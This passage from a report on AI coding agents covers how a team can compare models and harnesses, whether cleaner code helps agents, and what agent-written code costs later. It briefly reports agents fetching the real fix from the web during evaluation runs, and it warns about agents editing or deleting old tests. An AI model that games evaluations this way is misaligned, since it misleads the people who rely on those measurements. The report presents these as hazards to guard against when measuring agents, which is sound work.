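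Khatri's most practical result concerns a one-sentence warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took about a quarter less time. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but the explanation is plausible because the agent couldn't have known in advance how long the suite takes. Most of the near misses Khatri examined, however, came from poor design or careless implementation, which no description of the repository would have fixed.

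A team should probably keep such a file short and limit it to things an agent can't easily find out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a standing instruction only if its benefit justifies the recurring burden it adds. Instructions about house style may still help in ways these studies missed, because none of them measured the time spent reviewing code.

### Test one change at a time

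The online shop can find out whether its own developers should switch models, change harness or write an instruction file by replaying work it has already done. It can't determine this from published averages.

1. Collect past tasks. Each needs the original request, the code as it stood before the change, and tests that check the result. Choose them before running any agent, and include the kinds of work the team does most. Check that the request mentions everything the tests require. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks in a well-known benchmark of 731 whose main defect was a test that depended on something the instructions never stated.

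2. Hide the answers. Remove the later history of the code, keep the tests out of the agent's reach and cut off access to the internet. When Liu and Han left web access on in early runs, agents downloaded the real fix in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

3. Run the current setup at least twice. The difference between the runs shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, a second run showed a statistically significant gap of 3.4 points between two harnesses that had been almost level in the first.

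4. Change one thing. Try the new model in the old harness, then the old model in the new harness, with the same tasks and the same limits on time and spending. Switch off automatic updates, since popular harnesses can release new versions more than once a day. Test an instruction file separately, by adding it to an otherwise unchanged setup.

5. Test promising changes together. Changing only one factor at a time misses any gain that appears when two are combined. For a new model and a new harness, this means four setups: both old, each new one alone, and both new.

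6. Record the human time. Have developers write down how long they spend on the request, on supervision, on reading the result and on repairs until they would merge it. Don't let the same person judge the same task under two setups, because the second review will be quicker, and hide which setup produced the code where possible.

The last step can reverse the result. Suppose the shop's current setup solves 70 of 100 tasks. A developer needs 12 minutes to check each result and another hour to finish each failed task, for a total of 50 hours. A new setup solves 74 but produces longer changes that take 18 minutes each to check. The total rises to 56 hours, so the setup with the higher score takes the team longer. Harnesses can differ in how much checking they require even when their success rates are similar. Vats and Golev found that one tended to stop when it got stuck, while another more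 often returned plausible but wrong code, which a reviewer has to catch.

The number of tasks limits what the shop can learn. Before it starts, it should decide the smallest difference that would change its choice, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would usually reveal a 5-point one. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference takes 120 to 200 tasks, and that extra runs of the same tasks are a poor substitute for more tasks. A shop with 50 suitable tasks can spot a very bad choice or a large difference in cost, but will have to rely on published comparisons for the rest.

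Replaying old tasks also doesn't measure how much people improve with practice. To measure that, the shop would have to train a randomly chosen half of its developers, then keep the model and harness fixed for a few months while all of them do new work. Few teams will want to go without a new model for that long, which helps explain why there is much less evidence on learning than on models.

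## Test whether cleaner code raises the gain

The comparisons of models and harnesses tested different agents on the same code. Researchers have also tested the same agent on differently structured code, because many programmers believe that AI works better in well-structured code. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) calls refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, "an investment that pays returns on every subsequent AI session".

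If the claim is right, clean code and the tool are complements, as they were for the imaginary team whose tool added 10 in messy code and 35 in clean code. Four studies from 2026 are relevant. Each has at least one author employed by CodeScene or SonarSource, which sell software for measuring code quality and so benefit when teams value clean code. Even so, several of the results don't help the companies' case.

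### Short programs and the CodeHealth score

CodeHealth is CodeScene's score for a single file, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). It is based on the number and severity of code smells, which are patterns that make code hard for people to follow, such as deeply nested loops, long conditions and functions that do too much. CodeScene counts a file as healthy if it scores 9 or more.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models refactor 5,000 Python programs from programming contests, half of them healthy and half not. Each program was 60 to 120 lines long and passed its contest's tests. The researchers reran the tests after each refactoring and counted the program as broken if any test failed. Five medium-sized models, small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, refactored all 5,000 programs. Sonnet 4.5 refactored 1,000, first on its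 own and then inside Claude Code.

| Model | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The medium-sized models broke healthy programs about 15% to 30% less often than unhealthy ones. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the difference was not statistically significant, but the samples were much smaller, so the effect may still hold for better tools. Claude Code broke healthy programs 27% less often than unhealthy ones, similar to the medium-sized models, but the interval runs from 59% less often to 31% more often.

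The absolute difference matters more to a team. If the score caused the difference, starting from healthy code would prevent about one failure per 7 refactorings with Gemma and one per 70 with Claude Code.

Claude Code was also safe partly because it did little, mostly renaming variables and tidying the formatting. It left the score unchanged in about two-thirds of the programs it didn't break. It improved only 25% of the unhealthy programs without breaking them, compared with 69% for Sonnet 4.5 on its own.

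The healthy and unhealthy code came from different programs, which weakens the comparison. A hard contest problem may lead to code that is both messier and easier to break. Unhealthy code also gives a model more to change, and so more chances to make a mistake. But the study may understate the harm from really bad code, because it contained almost none. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026), which reused the 5,000 programs in a later experiment, reports that only 10 of them scored below 6.

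The score is a poor guide to any single file. Borg and colleagues tried to use the score, the program's length and a measure of the model's uncertainty to predict which programs the medium-sized models would break. The score was the most useful of the three, but the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

### The same repository, clean and messy

A fairer test is to give an agent the same task in two versions of the same software, one with cleaner code than the other. Such pairs don't occur naturally, so Trivedi and Schmitt built six for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). The versions range from roughly 26,000 to 137,000 lines of code.

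Three pairs started from clean private repositories at SonarSource. An agent made a messy version of each that looked like the work of a team without code review. It copied the same logic into several places, folded short functions into long ones and added unused code. The other three pairs started from public repositories, and an agent made the clean versions by fixing problems flagged by SonarQube, SonarSource's code-checking software. In both cases, the agent reran the tests as it went to check that the software still behaved the same. The versions in each pair shared their architecture and dependencies but differed greatly in cleanliness. In one pair, SonarQube flagged 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one.

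The researchers then wrote 33 tasks. They described how the software should behave afterwards without naming any files, so the agent had to find the right code itself. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times in each version, for 660 runs in total.

Cleaner code did not make the agent more successful. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. These scores left little room for improvement, but cleaner code might still help on harder tasks.

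The agent did use fewer tokens in clean code, reading 7.1% fewer and writing 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as a sign that it was less uncertain about its edits. Comments don't seem to explain the difference in token use. When the researchers evened out the comments in four of the pairs, the token comparison moved in favour of clean code in all four.

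Individual tasks varied widely around the average saving. Excluding six simple tasks that served as a check, the agent read fewer tokens in the clean version on 16 tasks and more on 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than 40% of the time. The change for a single task ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more. Much of this variation is noise, since among ten identical runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

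The saving came from tasks that involved several modules, the separate parts of a program, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the clean version. On tasks in a single dense, complicated piece of code, it read 1.8% more.

Two of the tasks suggest why. In a Java library called BCEL, the clean-up replaced two methods of several hundred lines each with short ones that call about ten clearly named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and read 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, a system for running data jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic without changing that logic. The agent had more places to look and no easier way to find the right one, and read 8% more tokens.

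The number of warnings removed is a poor measure of a clean-up. In the three public repositories, the cleaning agent removed 72% to 88% of the problems SonarQube had flagged, but SonarQube's measure of how hard the code is to follow, per thousand lines, fell by only 5% to 9%.

### Review costs and long files

Agents also read code when they review it. For *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) collected 465 pull requests that agents had written for 246 public repositories. Four agents reviewed each pull request, and a fifth fixed the problems they found. The researchers ran this process separately with the models DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and Sonnet 5.

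For pull requests of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The typical pull request touched files with a score of 2.8 in the worst group and 9.7 in the healthy group. That difference corresponds to 22% to 35% fewer tokens, or about 91,000 to 360,000 fewer per pull request. The extra reading in unhealthy code didn't lead the reviewing agents to write more comments.

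But unhealthy files were also far longer. The median file had 2,146 lines in the worst group and 128 in the healthy group. When the researchers adjusted for file length, the link between CodeHealth and cost was no longer distinguishable from zero for any of the three models.

They argue that bad structure raises the cost by making files longer. Their agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so finding the relevant part of a long file took more steps, and files often grow long because nobody has split them up sensibly. That is plausible, but some files are long for harmless reasons, such as containing a table of data, and the study can't separate these from badly structured files. A clean-up that raises the score without shortening the file may not make reviews cheaper.

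Length may matter less for other work. Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) found in *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* that CodeHealth weakly but consistently predicts the quality of AI-written tests. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that unhealthy Java and C++ files in that study also took more tokens to read than healthy files of the same length, but there was little difference in Python.

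### Why the results differ

Borg's models had one attempt at each program and could not run it, and Claude Code had its command line switched off. Trivedi and Schmitt's agent could build the software, run tests and try again. An agent that can check its own work may catch a mistake that messy code caused, but it would have to read more to do so. That would explain why messy code led to failures in Borg's experiment and extra tokens in Trivedi and Schmitt's, though neither experiment tested this.

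The gain from cleaner code probably also depends on the strength of the model. Starting from unhealthy code raised the break rate by 9 to 15 percentage points for the medium-sized models, about 3 points for Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 point for Claude Code. Trivedi and Schmitt also tried a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, but left it out because it failed too often for a useful comparison of token use, so their main findings omit the model whose success rate clean code was most likely to raise. A team that runs a small model on its own servers has a stronger reason to clean up its code than one that uses a leading agent.

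The size of the software also changes what makes a task hard. A model can read a 100-line program at once, so the main difficulty is tangled logic. In a large repository, the agent first has to find every place that needs to change. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 tasks in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* and found that the best predictors of failure were how scattered the required changes were and how large the repository was, though they did not measure code smells.

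None of the four studies tested whether AI agents work better when the code is structured so that a change touches fewer files. CodeHealth scores one file at a time, and Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately kept the architecture the same within each pair. If the online shop's new button requires changes in nine tidy files, a design that needs changes in only two might help an agent far more than further tidying would. Programmers who say that AI works better in well-structured code often mean this kind of structure.

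Two papers by researchers with no apparent link to a seller of quality tools come closest to checking the result on success. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did about as well on agent-written code as on developer-written code, as long as the code passed all earlier tests. However, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports gaps in success of up to 13.1%.

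All four studies also lack a comparison without AI, so none can show that clean code raises the gain from AI. Clean code helps people as well. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study of 39 commercial codebases in which files with low scores took considerably longer to work on and had more defects. Suppose a change to a messy file takes 10 hours by hand and 8 with AI, and the same change in a clean file takes 6 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI. With AI, cleaning up the file saves 3.2 hours per change, but AI makes the work 1.25 times as fast in both files.

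A team that already has the tool should clean the file if the 3.2 hours are worth more than the clean-up costs, whether or not AI's share of the benefit grows.

### Can an agent do the cleaning?

How much work a clean-up takes a team depends on how much of it they can hand to an agent. Hagatulah and colleagues tested an agent's refactoring on 24,620 contest programs in C++, Java and Python, using one medium-sized model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. The agent refactored every program twice, first on its own judgement and then with CodeScene's software, which it could use to list code smells and score its work. A refactoring counted as effective if the program still passed its tests and its score rose.

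Guidance raised the share of effective refactorings from 18% to 43% in C++, from 34% to 55% in Java and from 34% to 60% in Python. The agent mostly renamed things without guidance, but with it often split long functions into shorter ones, which improves the structure more but is easier to get wrong. In badly tangled code, it got this wrong so often that it was more likely to succeed without guidance. This was true of code that scored below 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python.

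A team that mainly fears breaking things should use a stricter threshold. Guidance stopped lowering the chance of passing the tests at about 8.0 in C++, 9.7 in Java and 9.6 in Python. Most of the Java programs were below 9.7, so guidance raised their average score but also made them more likely to fail the tests.

The researchers warn that none of these numbers is a general rule. Few programs had very low scores, and the estimate for Python is especially uncertain. CodeScene's server also crashed in 674 of the guided runs. These runs counted as failures, and the crashes were more common among the messier C++ programs. Most importantly, the agent had no access to the tests. A stronger agent that runs them after each edit would probably handle worse code.

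Guidance also used three to five times as many tokens, and it sometimes replaced one smell with another. In Java, the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Problems that span several files are harder still. *SmellBench* (2026) tested agents on smells planted in code from real repositories. The best combination, which used Sonnet 4.5, scored only 50.34 for removing them, largely because agents focused on one file at a time.

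Agents are therefore best suited to routine cleaning in files that are already in fair condition. Three experienced programmers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) say they divide the work this way, giving agents mechanical jobs such as removing dead code or updating dependencies. For the worst files, a developer should choose the new structure and make sure there are good tests before an agent changes anything. Old systems that lack tests or documentation need more preparation.

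### Which files to clean first

A clean-up pays off each time someone changes the file afterwards, so the file with the worst score is often the wrong place to start. The number of changes it takes to recover the cost is

changes needed = hours spent cleaning / hours saved per change

The online shop might have three candidates. All the figures here are invented:

| File | Changes per year | Saved per change | Cost of clean-up | Net result after a year |
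|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order history, 2,000 tangled lines | 100 | 20 minutes | 16 hours | 17 hours gained |
| Old invoice export, the worst score | 4 | 40 minutes | 24 hours | 21 hours lost |
| Settings page, minor smells | 60 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 1 hour lost |

The shop should start with the order history, where the clean-up breaks even after 48 changes, or about six months. Cleaning up the invoice export would take nine years to break even, so it should stay as it is unless the shop plans a lot of work on it, such as support for a new tax system.

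Token savings alone will rarely justify a clean-up. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens for a benchmark task, so a 7% saving is 280,000 tokens. Adding the largest saving on review, 360,000 tokens, gives 640,000 per change. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the shop would save 64 cents per change, or $64 over 100 changes. That pays for less than 40 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. This estimate is too high for cleaning just one file, because the 7% came from cleaning large parts of a repository.

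Fewer failures can be worth more, depending on the model. If a failed change takes two hours to repair, lowering the failure rate by 10 percentage points saves an average of 12 minutes per change. Borg and colleagues found a difference of roughly 10 points for medium-sized models. The 1.4-point difference for Claude Code would save less than two minutes per change and may not be real.

With a strong agent, most of the saving therefore has to come from reducing the time people spend directing the agent, checking its work and making changes by hand. None of the four studies measured that time, so the shop needs its own estimate. It can clean one file that changes often, then replay past tasks on the original and cleaned versions with the same agent, timing the developers' work as it would when comparing harnesses.

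Among files that change often, the best ones to clean up are long files that mix unrelated jobs and modules that new features regularly have to pass through. The clean-up should put each job in its own clearly named place and remove the old tangled code, as in BCEL. Adding helpers around the tangled code, as in Genie, can make matters worse. Long data tables and generated files can usually stay as they are.

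Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also suggest an automatic check to block any change that lowers a file's score. This spreads the effort over normal work and only affects files that someone is already changing. They recommend putting refactoring in a separate commit.

Cleaning code also takes time from other work, so a team can do only so much of it. One programmer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* spends about 20% of their time on refactoring. That leaves 80% for everything else, so the refactoring must make that work at least 25% more productive to make up for the lost time.

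## Check what agent-written code costs later

Clean code makes later changes faster, so a tool that produces messier code could lose some of the time it saves. Most of the trials measured time only until a developer finished or merged a change. If the tool saves three hours on a feature but colleagues lose five hours on the same code over the next year, such a trial would show a three-hour saving even though the company lost two hours overall.

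So far, researchers have found no clear disadvantage when people extend AI-assisted code that works, but they have found problems when agents build on unnoticed faults. They know much less about whether teams are losing their understanding of their own software.

### Hand the code to another developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with people. The two-phase experiment ran between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with professional developers.

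In phase 1, participants extended a small Java application for finding recipes, producing 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, but the researchers let people who preferred AI use it, so part of that difference may come from differences between the people who used AI and those who didn't.

In phase 2, 75 new developers each received a randomly chosen phase 1 solution and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from 90 minutes less for AI-assisted code to 38 minutes more. Code quality scores and test coverage were about the same for both kinds of code.

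Timing a second developer as they change the code shows how much work it creates later better than static metrics, which a program calculates without running the code. A complexity score only predicts how much longer later changes will take, and it can be wrong. In phase 2, developers made an already complicated method more complicated in 55% of the solutions that built on AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others. A code checker would have flagged this, yet the developers who built on AI-assisted code took no longer than the others.

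However, the trial can't rule out a substantial slowdown for the next developer. That developer spent an estimated 13% less time on code by habitual AI users, but the interval ran from 46% less to 33% more. The researchers had wanted at least 128 people in phase 2. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of them had to estimate their own working time.

The trial also covered only one handover, in a codebase of about 2,500 lines, and it predates the widespread use of agents. It did give an early sign that developers may add much more code when they use AI, a problem that agents could make worse. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library. Borg and colleagues warn that sheer volume can make a codebase hard to maintain, even if every file is easy to read.

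### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, following 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified adopters by a Cursor settings file in the repository and compared them with 1,380 similar projects without one.

In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines. In the second month, commits were up by 14.5%. After that, there was no significant gain in commits or lines added. But SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and neither increase faded.

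Most of the extra warnings appeared because there was more code. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase size and the pace of work, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher, which suggests that the code was also harder to follow.

It is tempting to conclude that the growing debt used up the gain in speed. The researchers do estimate that projects slow down as warnings and complexity build up. But by their own calculation, it would take a roughly threefold increase in complexity to cancel the effect of Cursor, far more than the 42% they observed. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. In months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings, the projects were still faster. (That comparison probably flatters the tool, because people are more likely to edit settings when they are busy.)

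The median project had only three contributors, who could drop the tool at any time. Companies may have stricter reviews and more reason to keep using the tool. At Microsoft, where engineers used newer agents, the gain was still there in the fourth month.

Agents can reduce some of the technical debt, but they don't reliably do so in practice. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 26.1% of agents' commits to open-source Java projects explicitly aimed to improve the code's structure. These commits made classes slightly smaller and simpler, but did not consistently reduce the number of code smells.

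### When agents build on agents' code

Agents may also do the later maintenance. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* compares how well they do it on agent-written and human-written code, with a method called CodeThread. For each of 1,377 benchmark tasks, the researchers emptied the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the benchmark task. The same model then attempted the task on both the agent's version and the human original.

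In 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), the model solved fewer tasks on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with many multi-file changes. GPT-5's results differed by about 3 points or less on three of the four benchmarks. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so the smaller gaps may be noise. In 36% of the 454 cases where a model succeeded on only one version, that version was the agent's.

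Failures were more likely when the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. In the online shop, the original export routine might stop with an error if a customer's record is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty file. Both pass the tests if no test covers that case, but a later feature may rely on the error. A language model that examined the failures could trace only about a fifth of them to such changes. The complexity and length of the agent's first version did not explain the failures either.

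Pan and colleagues distinguished two possible reasons for the drop, that the agent's code is hard to build on or that it is already wrong. They reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier code, including any faults. Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code.

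The gap was larger when all tests from earlier changes also had to pass:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The harm came from the cases where the agent's code already failed earlier tests. The 1.9% is so low partly because an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. One agent had to add a way to read a file comparison from a piece of text, and its code wrongly dropped the line endings. In the next task, it copied the faulty logic into another part of the program and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from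 the developers' code.

Where the agent's code passed the earlier tests, there was no measurable disadvantage. This refines the CodeThread result by suggesting that agents struggle with inherited faults rather than with the structure of agent-written code. The two findings partly conflict, since the code in CodeThread had also passed its tests, but differences between the tests may explain this. Pan and colleagues checked exactly what each earlier change was supposed to do, while a project's existing tests can miss a change in error handling. Their result for the new task alone also doesn't rule out a disadvantage of up to 4 points, as large as several of the gaps in CodeThread.

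A team that reviews its code would probably inherit fewer faults than these agents did. The agents never saw the tests used to evaluate them. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding step, which a team would notice at once. In another 26%, the failures involved missing or mismatched names and inputs, and some of these may have occurred only because the tests required the names the developers had chosen.

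Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that code will work with later changes. One agent adapted a scheduling library to a newer version of Python, but only in the parts the tests covered. Its code passed the tests for that change and the next one. In the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed because code developers added later relied on a definition the agent had never supplied.

### What the team no longer understands

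Technical debt is in the code, where a developer or a program can look for it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its system. The shop's export routine could be tidy and well tested while nobody on the team remembers why it leaves out cancelled orders. No developer needs to understand the whole system, but someone has to understand each part the team may need to change.

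*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts, mostly by practitioners. They describe a loss of understanding that goes unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or explain it. Debugging then gets harder, and knowledge of the system becomes fragmented. The review identifies problems to look for but can't show how often they occur, because it searched for discussions of them and did not measure how common each experience was.

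Existing measurements mainly cover individuals. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and, without warning, asked the participants to find them. On average, participants were 20% faster in the code they had written by hand and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

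This test covered single methods, in the same session in which people had written them. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Neither result shows what a team of ten would still know about a large system after a year of using agents.

The maintenance experiments could not have detected this loss. Everyone in phase 2 of *Echoes of AI* was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. In a company, the author often returns to the code and benefits from remembering it. If AI weakens that memory, later changes could take longer even when a newcomer would find the code easy to change.

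### When the saving runs out

A simple calculation shows how large the later cost would have to be. Suppose the shop's spreadsheet feature takes 10 hours by hand and 7 with an agent, including review, so the agent saves 3 hours. Each later change to the feature takes 4 hours if a person wrote the original code, and somewhat longer if the agent did. Then

changes to break even = hours saved now / extra hours per later change

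| Later changes take | Extra hours per change | Changes until the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| No longer | 0 | Never |
| 5% longer | 0.2 | 15 |
| 10% longer | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 33% longer | 1.32 | 2.3 |

The last row uses the upper end of the interval from *Echoes of AI*, so the shop can't tell from that trial whether the saving lasts for two changes or forever. Using the agent is safe at every one of these rates for a settings page that changes once a year, but not for checkout code that changes every week.

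The table applies to choosing how to write one feature. A team deciding whether to use agents at all should also count the time agents save on later changes. If agents cut the time for each later change by 30%, a change that would take 4 hours by hand takes 3.08 hours, even with a 10% penalty for agent-written code. The team would lose time on these changes only if the penalty exceeded about 43%, because 0.7 times 1.43 is about 1.

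A penalty that keeps growing is more dangerous than a fixed one. Suppose the agent always saves 30% of the time, but each change it makes adds 2% to the time for the next, while hand-written code gets no harder to change. If all changes are the same size, the 20th would take longer than by hand, and the total time saved would be gone after about 35. No study has measured such a rate for people.

The evidence from agents suggests that their code may add later work more through occasional faults than through a small delay on every change. If, out of every five features, the agent leaves a hidden fault in one more than a person would, and each fault takes 6 hours to trace and repair, the extra repair work averages 1.2 hours per feature. The shop would keep 1.8 of the 3 hours it saved per feature.

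### Warning signs to track

The shop can replace these assumptions with its own data if it labels the commits that agents wrote. The following signs have no established thresholds, so the shop should compare each figure with its own earlier figures.

- Later changes to agent-written code start to take longer than similar changes elsewhere. This is the most direct sign, though the shop should compare changes of similar size and difficulty.
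- Earlier tests fail after an agent's change. Pan and colleagues advise running the tests from earlier tasks after every change an agent makes. The shop should also look closely whenever an agent edits or deletes an old test.
- Agents change input checks or error handling that the request didn't mention. A reviewer can ask for a test of the old behaviour before accepting the change.
- The code grows much faster than the number of useful features, or becomes more complex for its size. The total number of warnings is less informative, since it rises with the amount of code.
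- More merged changes need a repair within a month, or failures in the live system take longer to diagnose. Tavantzis and colleagues list reliability metrics among the signals that practitioners use to detect lost understanding.
- Nobody can explain a recent change without asking the agent. Once a month, the shop could pick an important piece of agent-written code and ask a developer who will have to maintain it what it does, why it works that way and what would break if it changed.

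## Assess old and large codebases

Legacy systems often show the last of these warning signs from the start, because nobody can explain the code, with or without an agent. Some of the largest recorded savings from AI come from old code, although many developers expect AI to do worst there. Both can be true because "legacy" covers at least six different problems, and agents handle some of them much better than others.

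### Six problems called "legacy"

Codebase size is already less of an obstacle than it was, because better models and search tools make it easier to find every place a change affects. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that one of Google's tools failed on files too long for its model, but that newer Gemini models can take in far more text.

A codebase's age alone causes few problems, because models were trained on plenty of old Java. Problems arise when the code relies on a different version of a library or standard from the one the model learned in training. Giving the agent the right documentation can often fix them.

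AI coding tools do worse in rare languages because their models were trained on few examples of them. Google's tool did worse in Dart than in Java, C++ or Python for this reason. More training would help with any language that has enough public code. But INNOQ points out that some languages exist only inside one company. For those languages, people have to supply the examples.

A better model can write missing tests, but they will record what the code does now, and someone who knows the business must decide whether that behavior is right.

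A capable model can pick up some unwritten rules from neighbouring files, such as a naming convention, but it can't work out others, such as that a shop leaves the delivery charge off one customer's invoices because of a deal a former manager made by phone.

Old systems also depend on other systems. The shop's invoice export might feed an accounting program whose code the shop has never seen, so the agent can't tell which files the program will reject. A company that owns both systems can give the agent access to both. Otherwise, the agent needs a test connection to the other system or help from a person who knows it.

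Waiting for better models is therefore reasonable when the obstacle is the size of the codebase or, in some cases, a rare programming language. The other obstacles mostly come from missing information, which somebody has to find and write down.

### The Stanford estimates

The figures that INNOQ relayed come from Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher at Stanford. INNOQ describes a survey of teams from 27 countries, but according to the transcript of AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, the researchers studied 136 teams at 27 companies and measured their code instead of asking their opinion. A model scored each commit roughly as a panel of 10 to 15 experts would have. The researchers counted changes to very recent code as rework, which cut an apparent average gain of 30–40% to about 15–20%.

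The table combines two charts from the slides for Denisov-Blanch's *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (2025).

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing projects | 15–20% | 0–10% |
| Popular languages, such as Python and Java | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Rare languages, such as COBOL and Haskell | 0–5% | −5% to 5% |

Task complexity seems to matter at least as much as codebase age, since gains were smaller on complex tasks in new projects than on simple tasks in existing ones. The numbers are rough. Denisov-Blanch calls them "orientative guidelines", and a heading in the same slides gives 30–35% for the first cell. Nobody assigned teams or tasks at random. Another chart from the talk shows gains falling steeply as a codebase grows from a thousand to ten million lines, but it is only an illustration.

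The estimates by project and complexity use data from the first quarter of 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. More recent data suggest that the gap between new and old code has persisted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026. After developers adopted AI, their pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% rise was not statistically significant, but the difference between newer and older repositories was.

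The difference may be due to programming language rather than age, since the company's old core is in Ruby and its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. The company also doubled its number of repositories during the study, so some developers may have moved to newer projects around the time they adopted AI. That would raise the count in new repositories and lower it in old ones even if AI helped equally in both.

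The evidence on COBOL is weaker still, because Denisov-Blanch gives one estimate for all rare languages. According to the INNOQ article, AI is unlikely to improve much at these languages soon, since insurers probably won't publish their core COBOL programs. That may be too pessimistic, because an agent can also learn from examples a company supplies privately. A team with a COBOL system should test current agents on its own past changes before accepting or rejecting the 2025 estimate.

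### What the agent didn't know about jsdom

The software jsdom imitates much of a web browser, and its main repository has just over a million lines of code. Its only active maintainer wrote on domenic.me about taking part in METR's 2025 trial, in which developers took 19% longer with AI. The maintainer completed 19 tasks, nine with AI allowed and ten without.

The biggest surprise was how badly the agent followed the project's style. When it wrote tests, it left out the link to the original bug report and repeated the test's name in two places. It also made up new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. The agent had access to many correct examples in the neighbouring folders but didn't use them. The maintainer kept adding rules to the prompt until the agent could write three or four tests in a row without corrections. Then it would go wrong again, and the maintainer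 had to start a new session with the same prompt.

The agent's knowledge of web standards, which jsdom is meant to reproduce exactly, was also outdated. Older types of CSS rule (the rules that control a page's appearance) each have a numbered constant, but newer types don't. A Gemini model kept inventing a constant, with the value 16, for a new type. Pasting in a link to the standard didn't help much, because the harness couldn't turn the page into text the model could easily use.

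These failures have different remedies. A better model might follow the examples in neighbouring folders, and a better harness could supply the current standard. Written rules helped even with early-2025 models. The maintainer hadn't put any in a permanent file because it didn't seem worth the effort for nine tasks. That was probably right for a few weekends of work, but it wouldn't be for a team that uses agents every day.

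The agents also couldn't coordinate changes across several repositories. That limit has eased. Later the same year, an agent at a Brazilian bank was planning work across nine repositories.

### Where old code gained most

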